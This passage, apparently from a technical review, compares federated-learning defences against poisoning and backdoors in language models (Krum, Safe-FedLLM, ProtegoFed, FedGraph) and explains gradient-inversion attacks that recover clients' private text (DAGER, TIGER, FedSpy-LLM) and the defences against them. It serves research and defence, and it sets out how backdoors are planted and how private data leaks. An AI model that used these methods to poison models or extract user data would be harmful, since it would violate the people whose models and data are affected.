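Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" in their abstract. Their results support this only when at least half of the clients hold poisoned data, and Krum was never guaranteed to work under that condition.

Ye and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues therefore reached opposite verdicts on Krum with models of the same size. Their set-ups compare as follows:

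| | Unsafe answers | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B |
| Attacker's aim | comply with any harmful request | fixed output after a trigger |
| Clients with bad data | 3 of 10, malicious | varied, all honest |
| Bad share of their data | all of it | 10% |
| Other training data | chatbot conversations | trivia questions, identically distributed |
| LoRA rank | 32 | 4 |
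| Result with Krum | almost no protection | near-complete protection below half |

The number of parameters can't explain the difference. The attacker's aim is a plausible cause, because an honest client's training is more like training to comply with harmful requests than training to print a fixed sentence after "cf". But the spread of the honest updates and the number of updates Krum could compare also changed. Running both attacks with the same clients and the same draws would separate the effect of the attacker's aim from the effects of the other two changes.

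The second experiment also suggests that a server should compare clients' updates early in training. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the combined update pointed in the backdoor's direction, a measure related to the backdoor strength discussed earlier. This share rose quickly, peaked and then shrank, because a client whose model has already learned the trigger has little left to change, so its later updates resemble those of clients with clean data. If unsafe answers follow the same course, a comparison at round 100 would miss most of the evidence.

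### The same defences on two base models

Changing the model while keeping the attack is a fairer test of whether a result carries over between language models. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe-FedLLM* with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same kinds of chatbot conversations and unsafe answers as Ye and colleagues, again with three malicious clients out of ten and three clients per round. The table shows the share of replies that MD-Judge rated safe, averaged over the four dataset combinations.

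| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Share of damage removed, Llama | Share of damage removed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.5 | 95.9 | – | – |
| Plain mean, attacked | 10.2 | 34.9 | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 11.3 | 59.2 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| DnC | 10.8 | 63.9 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| FLAME | 11.2 | 63.8 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| FoolsGold | 11.0 | 45.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 8.3 | 41.6 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
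| Residual reweighting | 8.8 | 35.0 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

None of these defences helped on Llama. On Qwen, three of them removed between 40% and 48% of the damage, and FLAME's best single result was a gain of 38 points. Testing only on Llama would therefore have missed defences that help considerably on a model of almost the same size. The small number of clients drawn per round can't fully explain the failures on Llama, because the server also drew three per round on Qwen.

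The ranking of the defences carried over better than the verdict on them. Across eight methods (these six, the plain mean and LASA, a newer aggregation rule), the rank correlation between the two models is +0.67. This is below the 0.74 needed for statistical significance with eight methods, and the Llama ranking rests on gaps of three points or less.

Tao and colleagues don't explain why the base model matters so much. Qwen gave more safe replies before and after the attack, so its original safety training may have been harder to erase. If so, more of that training would have survived under a defence that kept attackers out of only some rounds.

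The paper's main text compares the new defence with classical ones only on Llama, and concludes that traditional defences fail when clients fine-tune with LoRA. The Qwen results that contradict this are in an appendix. Researchers who propose a defence have a reason to show older ones failing, and little reason to spend time tuning them. Most of the evidence in this section therefore warrants caution, because the teams that tested the classical defences were usually promoting a replacement.

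### A classifier for LoRA updates

Tao and colleagues built Safe-FedLLM on the idea that unsafe training leaves a recognisable direction in the LoRA matrices:

1. Before training, the server simulates clients with ordinary and unsafe data and records how the *B* matrices in the model's first layer change.
2. It scales each record to the same length, so that only the direction counts, and fits a simple linear classifier to separate the two kinds.
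3. During training, it scores each client's update with the classifier and gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

The classifier becomes less precise as training goes on, because the shared model moves away from the one used in the simulation. So in the strongest version of the defence, each client also trains a second, "shadow" set of LoRA matrices that never mixes with the shared model. On Llama, this version caught more than 99% of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the honest ones. On both models, it brought safe replies back to the level seen without an attack. The run took five minutes longer than the original two hours and 35 minutes, but each client needed twice as much graphics memory.

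This finding can be true even though Ye and colleagues found no difference between honest and malicious updates. They looked for clusters in the overall similarity of the updates, where ordinary variation can hide a small difference. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which few directions distinguish the two kinds of update.

The labels are also the main weakness of the method. The server trained its classifier on other samples from the same datasets that the attackers used, and a real attacker may use different data. The client also trains the shadow matrices, so a client that controls its own software could train them on harmless data and still send an unsafe update for the shared model.

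Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that all clients must start from the same random LoRA matrices as the simulation, and that a classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another. The method carried over from Llama to Qwen, but an operator who changes models should expect to train a new classifier. Without the shadow matrices, the method's advantage was uncertain. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails on Qwen, the two simpler versions reached 58% and 57% safe replies, compared with 67% for DnC.

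### Poison in every client's data

If every client holds some poisoned examples, the server has no clean update to choose. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the clients clean their own data before training starts. Each client computes every training example's gradient for one small LoRA matrix in the last layer, converts these gradients into frequencies, and clusters the examples. It sends the server only the centre of its largest cluster. The server clusters these centres, finds the one typical of most clients, and sends it back. Each client then keeps the examples that fall in the same cluster as this shared centre.

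The method relies on how a model learns a backdoor. The model learns to give the same output to many different questions, which is easier than learning a separate answer to each, and the difference shows in the gradients.

The researchers gave 25 clients question-and-answer data with 10% poisoned examples each. These are the average attack success rates on Vicuna-7B over four datasets and four kinds of trigger:

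| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88.7 |
| FreqFed | 83.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7 |
| Krum | 80.6 |
| Median | 77.1 |
| FoundationFL | 68.4 |
| GraCeFul, which each client runs alone | 20.1 |
| ProtegoFed | 0.0 |

Krum and the median perform poorly here because every client has poisoned data. They would face the same difficulty on MNIST under that condition, so their results are not evidence about language models in particular. GraCeFul, a method for cleaning data in centralised training, is the more meaningful comparison because it also inspects individual examples. However, each client has too few examples to cluster reliably without the shared centre.

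ProtegoFed reduced the attack success rate to zero on all nine base models tested, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-2-70B. Its precision was less consistent. On the smallest model, only about 53% of the examples it removed were poisoned, so it discarded roughly 9% of the clean data, though this didn't reduce accuracy.

The undefended runs in the same experiment are useful evidence on model size, because the data and the trigger stayed the same:

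| Base model | Parameters | Attack success rate, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 98.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7 billion | 78.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 99.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 91.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 99.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 97.9 |

The rate hardly changes between 3 and 70 billion parameters within the Llama family. Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, differs by 21 points from Llama-2-7B, which is the same size. The choice of base model mattered more than the number of parameters, as it did for the classical defences on Llama and Qwen.

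ProtegoFed protects honest clients from bad data but not from a malicious client, which would skip the cleaning. It also needs clean examples to outnumber bad ones at enough clients to make the shared centre reliable. All the attacks in these tests used the same target output, a sentence inviting the user to click a link. An attacker who varied the output might leave a fainter pattern.

### When agreement is the warning sign

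Krum selects updates that lie close to others, whereas Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, treat unusually close agreement as suspicious. They argue that honest clients have different data and so send varied updates, while malicious clients all work towards the same backdoor. The server links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8). It then describes each client by its position in the network, such as how many links it has and how often it connects others, and removes the clients whose positions differ from the majority's.

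In the tests, all ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds, and four were malicious. The table shows detection on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, averaged over five ways of planting a backdoor that makes the model respond negatively:

| Detector | Recall | Honest updates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 19.0 | 49.5 |
| FreqFed | 23.3 | 51.7 |
| FedGraph | 95.5 | 2.3 |

FLAME and FreqFed did worse than removing updates at random. They removed about half of the honest updates and less than a quarter of the malicious ones, which raised the attackers' share of the average from 40% to just over half. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, detectors that threw out honest updates made the attack stronger.

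FreqFed's result is the opposite of what Zhao, Hu and Liu found, although they also had four affected clients out of ten and a model of seven billion parameters. Their clients had identically distributed data, so the clean updates would have formed a tight group. Here the clients' data were moderately heterogeneous, and the attackers' updates formed the tight group. This would explain the reversal, but the experiments also differed in the number of rounds, the triggers and the slight enlargement of the attackers' updates.

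FedGraph also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, without a classifier to retrain. Chen and colleagues report that it consistently kept attack success below 10%, but success remained between 29% and 50% when the attack aimed to make the models misclassify the sentiment of film reviews. Most of these successes were ordinary errors, since the models gave the attacker's answer about as often without the trigger.

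A more serious doubt is whether the models still worked. A model that gave every word fragment in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary, which is 32,000 for LLaMA2. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 255,749 after training with the plain mean, which is worse than uniform guessing, and 353 with FedGraph, which is still very poor for a model of this kind. Either the attack and the training broke the models or the perplexity was measured incorrectly. In both cases, the low attack rates are weaker evidence than they would be from a model that clearly still worked.

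### Watching the normalisation layers

A server can also screen clients using a very small part of each update. Language models contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a steady scale and have few parameters. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) have the server record how each client changes these parameters. The server then compares these changes with the latest changes from every client it has seen and decides statistically whether they form one group or two. If there are two, it drops the group that deviates more.

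The researchers tested FedLNS on three small models, built like GPT, BERT and LLaMA. The server drew 20 of 200 clients each round. Malicious clients replaced every word fragment the model should predict with a random one, a text version of label flipping. With 40% of clients malicious, FedLNS achieved a perplexity 3.9% to 18.6% lower than the best of six older methods across the three models.

On the GPT-style model with identically distributed data, the attack raised perplexity by 28% with the plain mean, which has no defence, compared with the same method without an attack. Measured the same way, the rise was 18% with the median, 17% with Multi-Krum and 15% with FLAME. Trimmed mean (36%) and norm clipping (48%) did worse than no defence. FedLNS limited the rise to 3%.

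The test is a weak guide to fine-tuning for several reasons. The clients trained the models from scratch, and even without an attack the GPT-style model had a perplexity of about 1,250, as if it were choosing at random among 1,250 equally likely word fragments. Li and colleagues scored each run at its best point, which understates damage that appears later, and they excluded attackers who disguise their changes to the normalisation layers. A more basic problem is that LoRA normally leaves those layers fixed, so clients who fine-tune in the usual way would send the server nothing for FedLNS to examine.

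## Recovering private data from gradients: from digit images to text

In the attacks discussed so far, malicious clients tried to damage the shared model. In gradient inversion, the server tries to reconstruct a client's private data from the update it sends. The server can do this while following the training procedure exactly, so the client has no way of noticing.

The standard MNIST network is unusually vulnerable because its first layer is fully connected. If a client trains on a single image, the attacker can recover every pixel by dividing one gradient by another.

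### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel *x* by its own weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a bias *b*. Call the total *z*, and let *δ* be the rate at which the model's error changes with *z*. A small increase in *w* raises *z* by *x* times as much, while a small increase in *b* raises *z* by the same amount. Therefore

gradient of *w* = *δx*, and gradient of *b* = *δ*

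The first divided by the second is *x*, whatever the value of *δ*, as long as it isn't zero.

If an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and a unit has *δ* = 0.4, the client sends the weight gradients 0.08, 0.36 and 0.20 and the bias gradient 0.40. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the pixel values. The attacker doesn't need the label or the model's weights. The standard network has 200 units in this layer, and the attacker can recover the whole image from any one of them that has a non-zero bias gradient.

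With two images, the client sends the average of their gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Its gradients (*δ* = 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second image | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Its gradients (*δ* = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Average gradients | 0.09 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.25 |
| Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.46 | |

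The last row is a mixture, 80% of the first image and 20% of the second. If the second *δ* were −0.1, the division would give −0.07, 1.17 and 0.57, which isn't a valid image. But many networks use units that switch off for some inputs. If a unit is off for the second image, its *δ* for that image is 0, so the division still gives the first image exactly.

Local training mixes the data further. A client that runs FedAvg on 600 digits sends the sum of many steps, so the division returns a blend of up to 600 images. If the client had only one image, the formula would still recover it after any number of plain gradient steps, because each step changes the weights by a multiple of that image.

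### Gradient matching in deeper image networks

A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the picture, so its weight gradient adds up contributions from every position. Dividing that gradient by the bias gradient gives a weighted average of small patches. ResNet-18 ends with a fully connected layer, but the same division there recovers only the layer's input, which is a summary of the picture.

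Attackers on such networks use gradient matching instead. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the problem as

find the *x*′ that minimises ‖∇*L*(*w*, *x*′) − *g*‖²

where *g* is the gradient the client sent, *w* is the current model and *L* is its error. The attacker starts with a random image *x*′, computes the gradient it would produce, adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to *g*, and repeats. This requires the model's weights, which the server has. It can also settle on a wrong image whose gradient happens to be similar, so many attackers add a preference for natural-looking pictures, sometimes with an image generator.

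### What a word's embedding gives away

Gradient matching is harder with text than with images. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's embedding. An attacker can adjust an embedding's values like pixel values, but the result rarely equals the embedding of a real token, so the attacker has to replace it with the nearest one that does. The attacker must also put the tokens in the right order.

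However, the embedding table can reveal the tokens without any optimisation. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) explains that only the tokens in the client's batch receive a non-zero gradient in this table. The same fact helped to hide backdoors behind rare words. Here it lets the server see which tokens the client used but not their order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" look alike.

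This leak depends on how the client trains:

- **Tied embeddings.** Some models use the same table a second time, to score every token as a possible next word. Every row then gets a gradient, and looking for non-zero rows no longer works. But the gradient of a token's score is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it was the correct next token. Tokens that really occur therefore get a push of the opposite sign, which an attacker might still detect. None of the recent attacks described below relies on this signal.
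- **Frozen embeddings.** If the client leaves the table fixed, it sends no gradient for it. Feng and colleagues report that this costs no accuracy. It closes only this one route, because the other layers still leak.
- **LoRA.** The table normally stays fixed here too, and the server sees only the gradients of the two small matrices. At rank 8, each of these has at most eight independent directions, however many tokens the client used. In the very first step, *B* is zero, which makes the gradient of *A* zero as well. The gradient of *B* then reflects each token only after *A* has compressed it to eight numbers.

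### From dividing pixels to testing words

The first text attacks used the same method as the image attacks. Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG, 2019) adjusted embeddings to match the gradients and recovered part of the text, often in the wrong order. LAMP (2022) alternated between this step and reordering the tokens, using a separate language model to favour fluent sentences.

DAGER (2024) builds on the algebra behind the MNIST formula. In any linear layer, the weight gradient is the layer's inputs multiplied by the gradients of its outputs (Li and Li, 2026, *SOMP*). Each unit's gradient is therefore a mixture of the inputs, as in the two-image table. One mixture reveals little about them, but the mixtures from many units together show which space the inputs lie in.

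In the three-pixel example, both images satisfy *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 4*x*₃ = 0, so they lie on one plane. The average gradient lies on it too (0.09 + 0.37 − 0.46 = 0). An attacker can find the plane from two units with different mixtures of the images. This doesn't help much with images, because the plane contains infinitely many possible pictures. If the inputs were word embeddings, however, the attacker could go through the vocabulary and discard every word off the plane, such as one with the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives −0.5. Because text is discrete, this test is easier on text than on images, although gradient matching is harder.

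The test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has dimensions. Otherwise the inputs can span the whole embedding space, and every word passes whether or not it was in the batch. For a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the limit is about 4,000 tokens, or eight passages of 500 tokens each.

Token order is easier to recover from decoders than from encoders. In a decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, each token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can find the first token, then test which second token fits after it, and so on. In an encoder, such as BERT, each token's representation depends on the whole passage. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) calculates that arranging the tokens of just two 16-token passages by brute force would mean checking about 10³⁵ possibilities.

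### Newer attacks on text

Researchers score these attacks with ROUGE, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. "The man bit the dog" scores 100 on ROUGE-1 against "The dog bit the man", but only 60 on ROUGE-L.

Feng and colleagues built GRAB to attack encoders that clients train under realistic conditions, with frozen embeddings and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. GRAB estimates which units were off while it matches gradients, then searches for the best order of the recovered tokens. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training text, and under the realistic conditions it outperformed the best earlier attack by up to 48.5%.

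Li and Li designed SOMP for batches that mix long texts. It collects plausible tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences, and picks the few sentences whose gradients add up to the one the client sent. They tested it on GPT-J-6B, a decoder with six billion parameters, with film reviews of up to 512 tokens. These are the ROUGE-1 scores by number of reviews in the batch:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
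|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 31.9 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| DAGER | 99.2 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 69.3 |
| SOMP | 99.5 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 88.4 |

Length alone didn't stop DAGER, which recovered a single long review almost perfectly. The trouble came from mixing several.

*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) combined gradient matching with the span test and attacked models from BERT up to Llama-3.1-70B. The attack first recovers the tokens, then orders them. To order them, it tries each token in the first position, keeps the one whose gradient best matches the client's, then moves to the next position. On Llama-2-7B with four film reviews, ordering the tokens raised ROUGE-L from 19.0 to 83.1, while ROUGE-1 stayed at 93.2. From BERT, the attack reconstructed a clinical note about a newborn in intensive care, nearly in the right order and with only the last letter of the baby's name missing.

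Larger models leaked more in tests by Meerza and colleagues. With 32 short sentences in a batch, ROUGE-1 was 66.7 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 87.2 on the 70-billion-parameter version. They describe the differences between model sizes as minimal, which fits the single-sentence scores (98.5 and 100) but not the 20-point gap with 32 sentences.

TIGER, by Kalikman and colleagues, adapts DAGER's span test, which rejects any token whose distance from the space exceeds a threshold. TIGER instead starts with random embeddings and moves them to reduce that distance across 15 layers, so a small error in the gradient need not rule out the right answer. On the decoder Gemma-3-4B, with 16-token passages and no defence, it scored 98.8 for one passage and 92.2 for eight. On the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, it scored 90.8 for one passage and 60.3 for 16, compared with 9.8 and 23.3 for LAMP.

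Recovery still degrades under several conditions. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores:

| What changes | Attack and model | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | FedSpy-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5 (1 sentence) | 52.3 (64 sentences) |
| Length | TIGER, EmbeddingGemma-300M | 90.8 (16 tokens) | 64.5 (256 tokens) |
| Noise | TIGER, Gemma-3-4B, 8 passages | 92.2 (none) | 19.4 (*σ* = 0.001) |
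| LoRA-type training | FedSpy-LLM, Llama-2-7B, 4 sentences | 96.6 (all weights) | 55.7 |
| Local training | SOMP, GPT-2 | 99.1 (2 passes) | 95.3 (10 passes) |
| 16-bit numbers | TIGER, Gemma-3-4B, 4 passages | 99.1 (32-bit) | 94.5 |

As text gets longer, recovery of word order declines more than recovery of the words themselves. In the second row, ROUGE-L, which is sensitive to word order, fell from 86.7 to 26.5. The lowest scores also overstate how much text was recovered. LAMP recovers very little from EmbeddingGemma, yet it scores around 20 on the larger batches, probably because common words match by chance. TIGER's 19.4 under noise may therefore reflect almost no recovery.

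Local training gave surprisingly little protection. A likely reason is the small learning rate of 0.0001, which hardly changes the model between steps, so the client's total update resembles one gradient over all its data. The FedRecover re-test on MNIST used a rate 300 times larger. Li and Li's results also suggest that the learning rate matters, since recovery rose to 99.8 when they cut it tenfold. But they don't say how many reviews the client held, and a client with thousands would be much harder to attack.

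Even a successful attack on text takes far longer than a division. Meerza and colleagues' runs on clinical notes took 14 hours with Llama-2-7B and 39 hours with BERT.

### How much noise is enough

The simplest defence is for the client to add random noise to each number before sending it. Published noise levels are hard to apply to other models because the protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, and researchers usually report only the noise. In the three-pixel example, if noise adds 0.01 to the second weight gradient and subtracts 0.01 from the bias gradient, the attacker gets 0.37 ÷ 0.39 = 0.95, close to the true 0.9. If the model has nearly finished training and both gradients are 100 times smaller, the same noise gives 0.0136 ÷ −0.006, or about −2.3.

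The loss of accuracy from added noise varies just as widely. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a set of invented facts and found that accuracy hardly changed until the noise's standard deviation *σ* exceeded 0.01. Meerza and colleagues, using BERT on film reviews, stopped at 0.00001, a thousand times lower, because accuracy fell substantially with more noise.

Ren and Zhang prove one reason why noise reduces accuracy. On a bowl-shaped error surface with a fixed learning rate, their bound on the extra error that noise leaves at the end of training grows with the square of *σ*, so doubling the noise quadruples the bound. More training doesn't remove this error. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the model keeps moving in a useful direction. They report a better balance of privacy and accuracy, but only on images (CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest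 X-rays).

Differential privacy, the formal version of this defence, also limits each example's influence and tracks the total privacy loss. Kalikman and colleagues say TIGER succeeds against differentially private training, but their test only adds noise. Li and Li also tested noise alone, and say a full evaluation remains to be done. Meerza and colleagues combined noise with clipping, which lowered FedSpy-LLM's score on BERT from about 77 to 59, but they give no privacy guarantee.

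### Compression and substituted words

A client can also compress its gradient by sending only some of the numbers. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) deleted 99% of the numbers at random. This weakened the early attacks on BERT, but DAGER's scores on decoders hardly changed. On Llama-2-7B with company emails, DAGER scored 96 with and without the deletions.

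That result is hard to explain. In the three-pixel example, deleting the second number from (0.09, 0.185, 0.115) moves it off the plane, so random deletion should spoil DAGER's test. Perhaps the deletions didn't reach the layers that DAGER uses. Until someone explains it, the experiment is weak evidence that compression fails against span attacks.

The paper's own defence, GHOST, changes the text before training begins. It replaces each token with one that has a nearby embedding but a different meaning, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal activity close to what the original text would produce. In one example, "six months" became "THREE kilometers". Even an attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly then recovers only the altered text. The method depends on a large vocabulary with many near neighbours, so it has no direct counterpart for digit images.

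GHOST kept ROUGE-1 between 1 and 8 against five attacks, including DAGER. Feng and colleagues also gave an attacker the complete altered text and full knowledge of the method. The best of five attempts to undo the replacements reached a ROUGE-1 of 29, which is low but well above 8. They ran the attacks on one sentence at a time, which is the hardest case for a defender.

The cost depends heavily on the model:

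| Model and task | No defence | Noise | 99% deleted | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased), film reviews, accuracy | 92 | 56 | 90 | 82 |
| BERT-large (cased), film reviews, accuracy | 91 | 88 | 90 | 83 |
| BERT-large (uncased), ten question topics, accuracy | 66 | 19 | 61 | 47 |
| Llama-2-7B, emails, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.4 | – | 3.4 | 5.6 |

On the same task, the same noise lowered one BERT model's score by 36 points and another's by three. GHOST raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity on news stories from 3.3 to 58.7, though Feng and colleagues call its effect on text generation minor. They could not run DAGER, their strongest attack, with noise because of an error in its code, so they could not compare how well GHOST and noise defend against it.

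Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server receives only the sum of many clients' updates. Meerza and colleagues exclude it from their study, and Kalikman and colleagues list it among the defences they haven't tested. It would enlarge the mixture the attacker has to separate, but it would also stop the server from running Krum or a detector, which require individual updates.

### Whether failed attacks understate the risk

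Kalikman and colleagues argue that when older attacks fail on large batches or noisy gradients, the failure may reflect the attack's limits more than the client's safety. In two of their tests, an operator who had tried only DAGER would have judged the set-up safe. With noise of *σ* = 0.00001 on the gradients of a single passage, DAGER scored 0 and TIGER 97.4. When the client stored its gradients as 16-bit numbers, which isn't meant as a defence, DAGER scored 0 and TIGER 94.5.

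It is less certain how much the older attacks understate the risk. DAGER's zeros partly reflect its settings, since Kalikman and colleagues kept a strict first-layer threshold that even slight noise can exceed. Meerza and colleagues report a score of 70.9 for DAGER on BERT with the same level of noise. That score is also questionable, because they report a lower one, 63.6, for the same task without noise, and noise shouldn't help an attacker. A fairer comparison would re-tune DAGER's thresholds for each noise level.

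The experiments also favour the attacker. TIGER requires the number of passages and the length of each. Most of its decoder tests used 16-token passages, with ten batches per setting, and its score of 71.1 at the highest noise level applies to a single passage. These results show that a gradient can leak text, but not that a server could read a phone's messages after a day of local training.

As with MNIST, keeping language data on the device doesn't keep them private if the server sees individual gradients, because the algebra that exposes a digit applies to every linear layer in a language model. The amount that leaks has to be measured again, since it depends on the number of tokens, the width of the model, the learning rate and whether the client uses LoRA. The best attack also changes. Division fails beyond the first layer of a small network, and the ranking of text attacks varies between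 models. With 32 short sentences, DAGER scored 91.2 on GPT-2 and 15.3 on BERT, while FedSpy-LLM scored 63.6 and 45.4.

Defence results carry over least from digit images to text. A noise level that blurs reconstructed digits may leave a sentence readable or ruin the model, and an operator can't tell from tests against DLG or LAMP whether a defence would stop a newer attack.

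## Designing an experiment that tests transfer

Most comparisons between MNIST and a larger system change the data, the network, the training schedule and the number of attackers all at once. A better test changes them one at a time, and the experimenter decides beforehand what would count as transfer.

### Fix the claim first

The claim may concern the size of an effect, the ranking of methods or the verdict on a defence. Each needs its own measure and threshold:

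| Claim | What to measure | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Size | share of damage removed in each setting | the shares differ by less than 0.15 |
| Ranking | rank correlation between the settings | at least 0.5 |
| Verdict | accuracy lost to the attack, and to the defence when nobody attacks | under five points and under two points |

Experimenters have to set the threshold for transfer before the first run, because afterwards they could describe almost any result as partial transfer. If an operator can tolerate losing only one point of accuracy, the threshold should be one point.

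For a claim about size, the whole 95% interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small, noisy experiment rarely finds one.

### Separate the dataset from the network

Training the standard fully connected network and ResNet-18 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 gives four cells, which are enough to separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of the model. Padding the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copying them into three colour channels gives both datasets the same format, so the fully connected network has 3,072 inputs and 656,810 parameters on both. With 50,000 training images from each dataset split equally among 100 clients, each client gets 500. The server should pick the same clients in the same rounds in every cell, so that the attackers get the same opportunities.

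Suppose a defence removes these shares of the damage (invented numbers):

| | Fully connected | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

- **Dataset effect.** Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes the share by −0.20 with the fully connected network and −0.50 with ResNet-18, an average of −0.35.
- **Network effect.** Moving to ResNet-18 changes it by −0.10 on MNIST and −0.40 on CIFAR-10, an average of −0.25.
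- **Interaction.** The dataset effect with ResNet-18 minus the dataset effect with the fully connected network is −0.50 − (−0.20) = −0.30.

The usual comparison changes the data and the network together, and the result falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Switching to photographs alone accounts for 0.20 of that 0.60 fall, and changing the network alone accounts for 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both change, so neither change explains the whole fall by itself.

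The margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for either average effect. If the share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10 and each cell has six runs, the 95% margins are about ±0.17 for the interaction and ±0.09 for each average effect.

*TinyGuard* (2026), which proposes a lightweight defence, comes close to this design. It tests a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. However, both datasets consist of small greyscale images in ten classes, so the design tests the effect of changing the network better than the effect of changing the data. The paper's LoRA test uses a different transformer and only Fashion-MNIST, so it can't separate the two effects.

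There is some reason to expect the choice of network to affect the results. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) compares three image networks. At one learning rate for honest clients, a backdoor could become stronger and last longer in VGG17, which has 20 million parameters, than in the two smaller networks. The paper attributes this to VGG17's greater capacity, much as Wang and colleagues did for their wider networks.

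### Extend to text one step at a time

The first step into text can keep nearly the same network. The experimenter takes news stories on four topics, counts how often each of 3,072 common words appears, and feeds the counts to the fully connected network. The network then has 655,604 parameters, almost the same as in the image cells. Later steps keep the stories and change the model:

| Model | What changes from the row above | Numbers in one update |
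|---|---|---|
| Word counts, fully connected network | images become word counts | 655,604 |
| LSTM | the model sees word order | about 0.9 million |
| BERT-sized transformer, random starting weights | architecture, size and vocabulary | about 110 million |
| The same transformer, pretrained | pretraining | about 110 million |
| The same transformer with LoRA | which weights the clients train | about 0.3 million |
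| Seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA | size, architecture and pretraining data | about 4.2 million |

Every step of the experiment divides the stories in the same way among 100 clients, with 500 stories each. Ten clients are malicious, and the server samples 20 clients per round, which gives Krum enough updates to compare. Ye and colleagues sampled only three per round in their experiments. Every model has to name a story's topic, which the largest model does by writing it out, so accuracy measures the same thing at every step.

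The three BERT-sized versions are worth the effort because going directly from the LSTM to a pretrained model with LoRA would change almost everything at once.

Some models need more rounds than others to converge. The experimenter can follow Dao and colleagues and start the attack only after convergence, then run it for the same length of time at every step. This keeps the number of malicious updates the same but does not test attacks early in training.

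### What cannot stay the same

No word is equivalent to a white square used as a backdoor trigger in images. The experimenter can report how often each trigger occurs in honest data and how often it produces the attacker's chosen output before any poisoning. It also helps to try several triggers on each model. If attack success varies by 30 percentage points between triggers on one model, a 20-point gap between two models tested with different triggers could be due to the triggers alone.

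**Pretraining.** A large model is already pretrained when federated training begins, unlike an LSTM trained from scratch. Reporting each model's accuracy before federated training shows how much it had already learned. The last step should use two base models, because several classical defences failed on Llama but helped on Qwen.

When a model writes free text, the right measure of an attack's harm depends on what the attacker wants. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores three poisoning attacks in different ways. For attacks that insert code, for example, it counts how often the target code appears.

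Measures can also give conflicting results within one experiment, as they did for Ye and colleagues. With WildChat conversations and BeaverTails attack data, Krum increased the damage by 9% according to MD-Judge but reduced it by 23% according to a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply. An experimenter should keep topic accuracy and attack success as the main measures at every step, and report every free-text measure added at the last step.

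*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists details that work well as a reporting template, including the amount of poisoned data, whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data, performance on the original task before and after poisoning, and whether the poison survives further training. A report on a federated experiment should also include the number of malicious updates and whether the malicious clients share a dataset. Dao and colleagues found that sharing a dataset strongly affects Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last, though most papers do not address it.

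### Tune attacks and defences again in every cell

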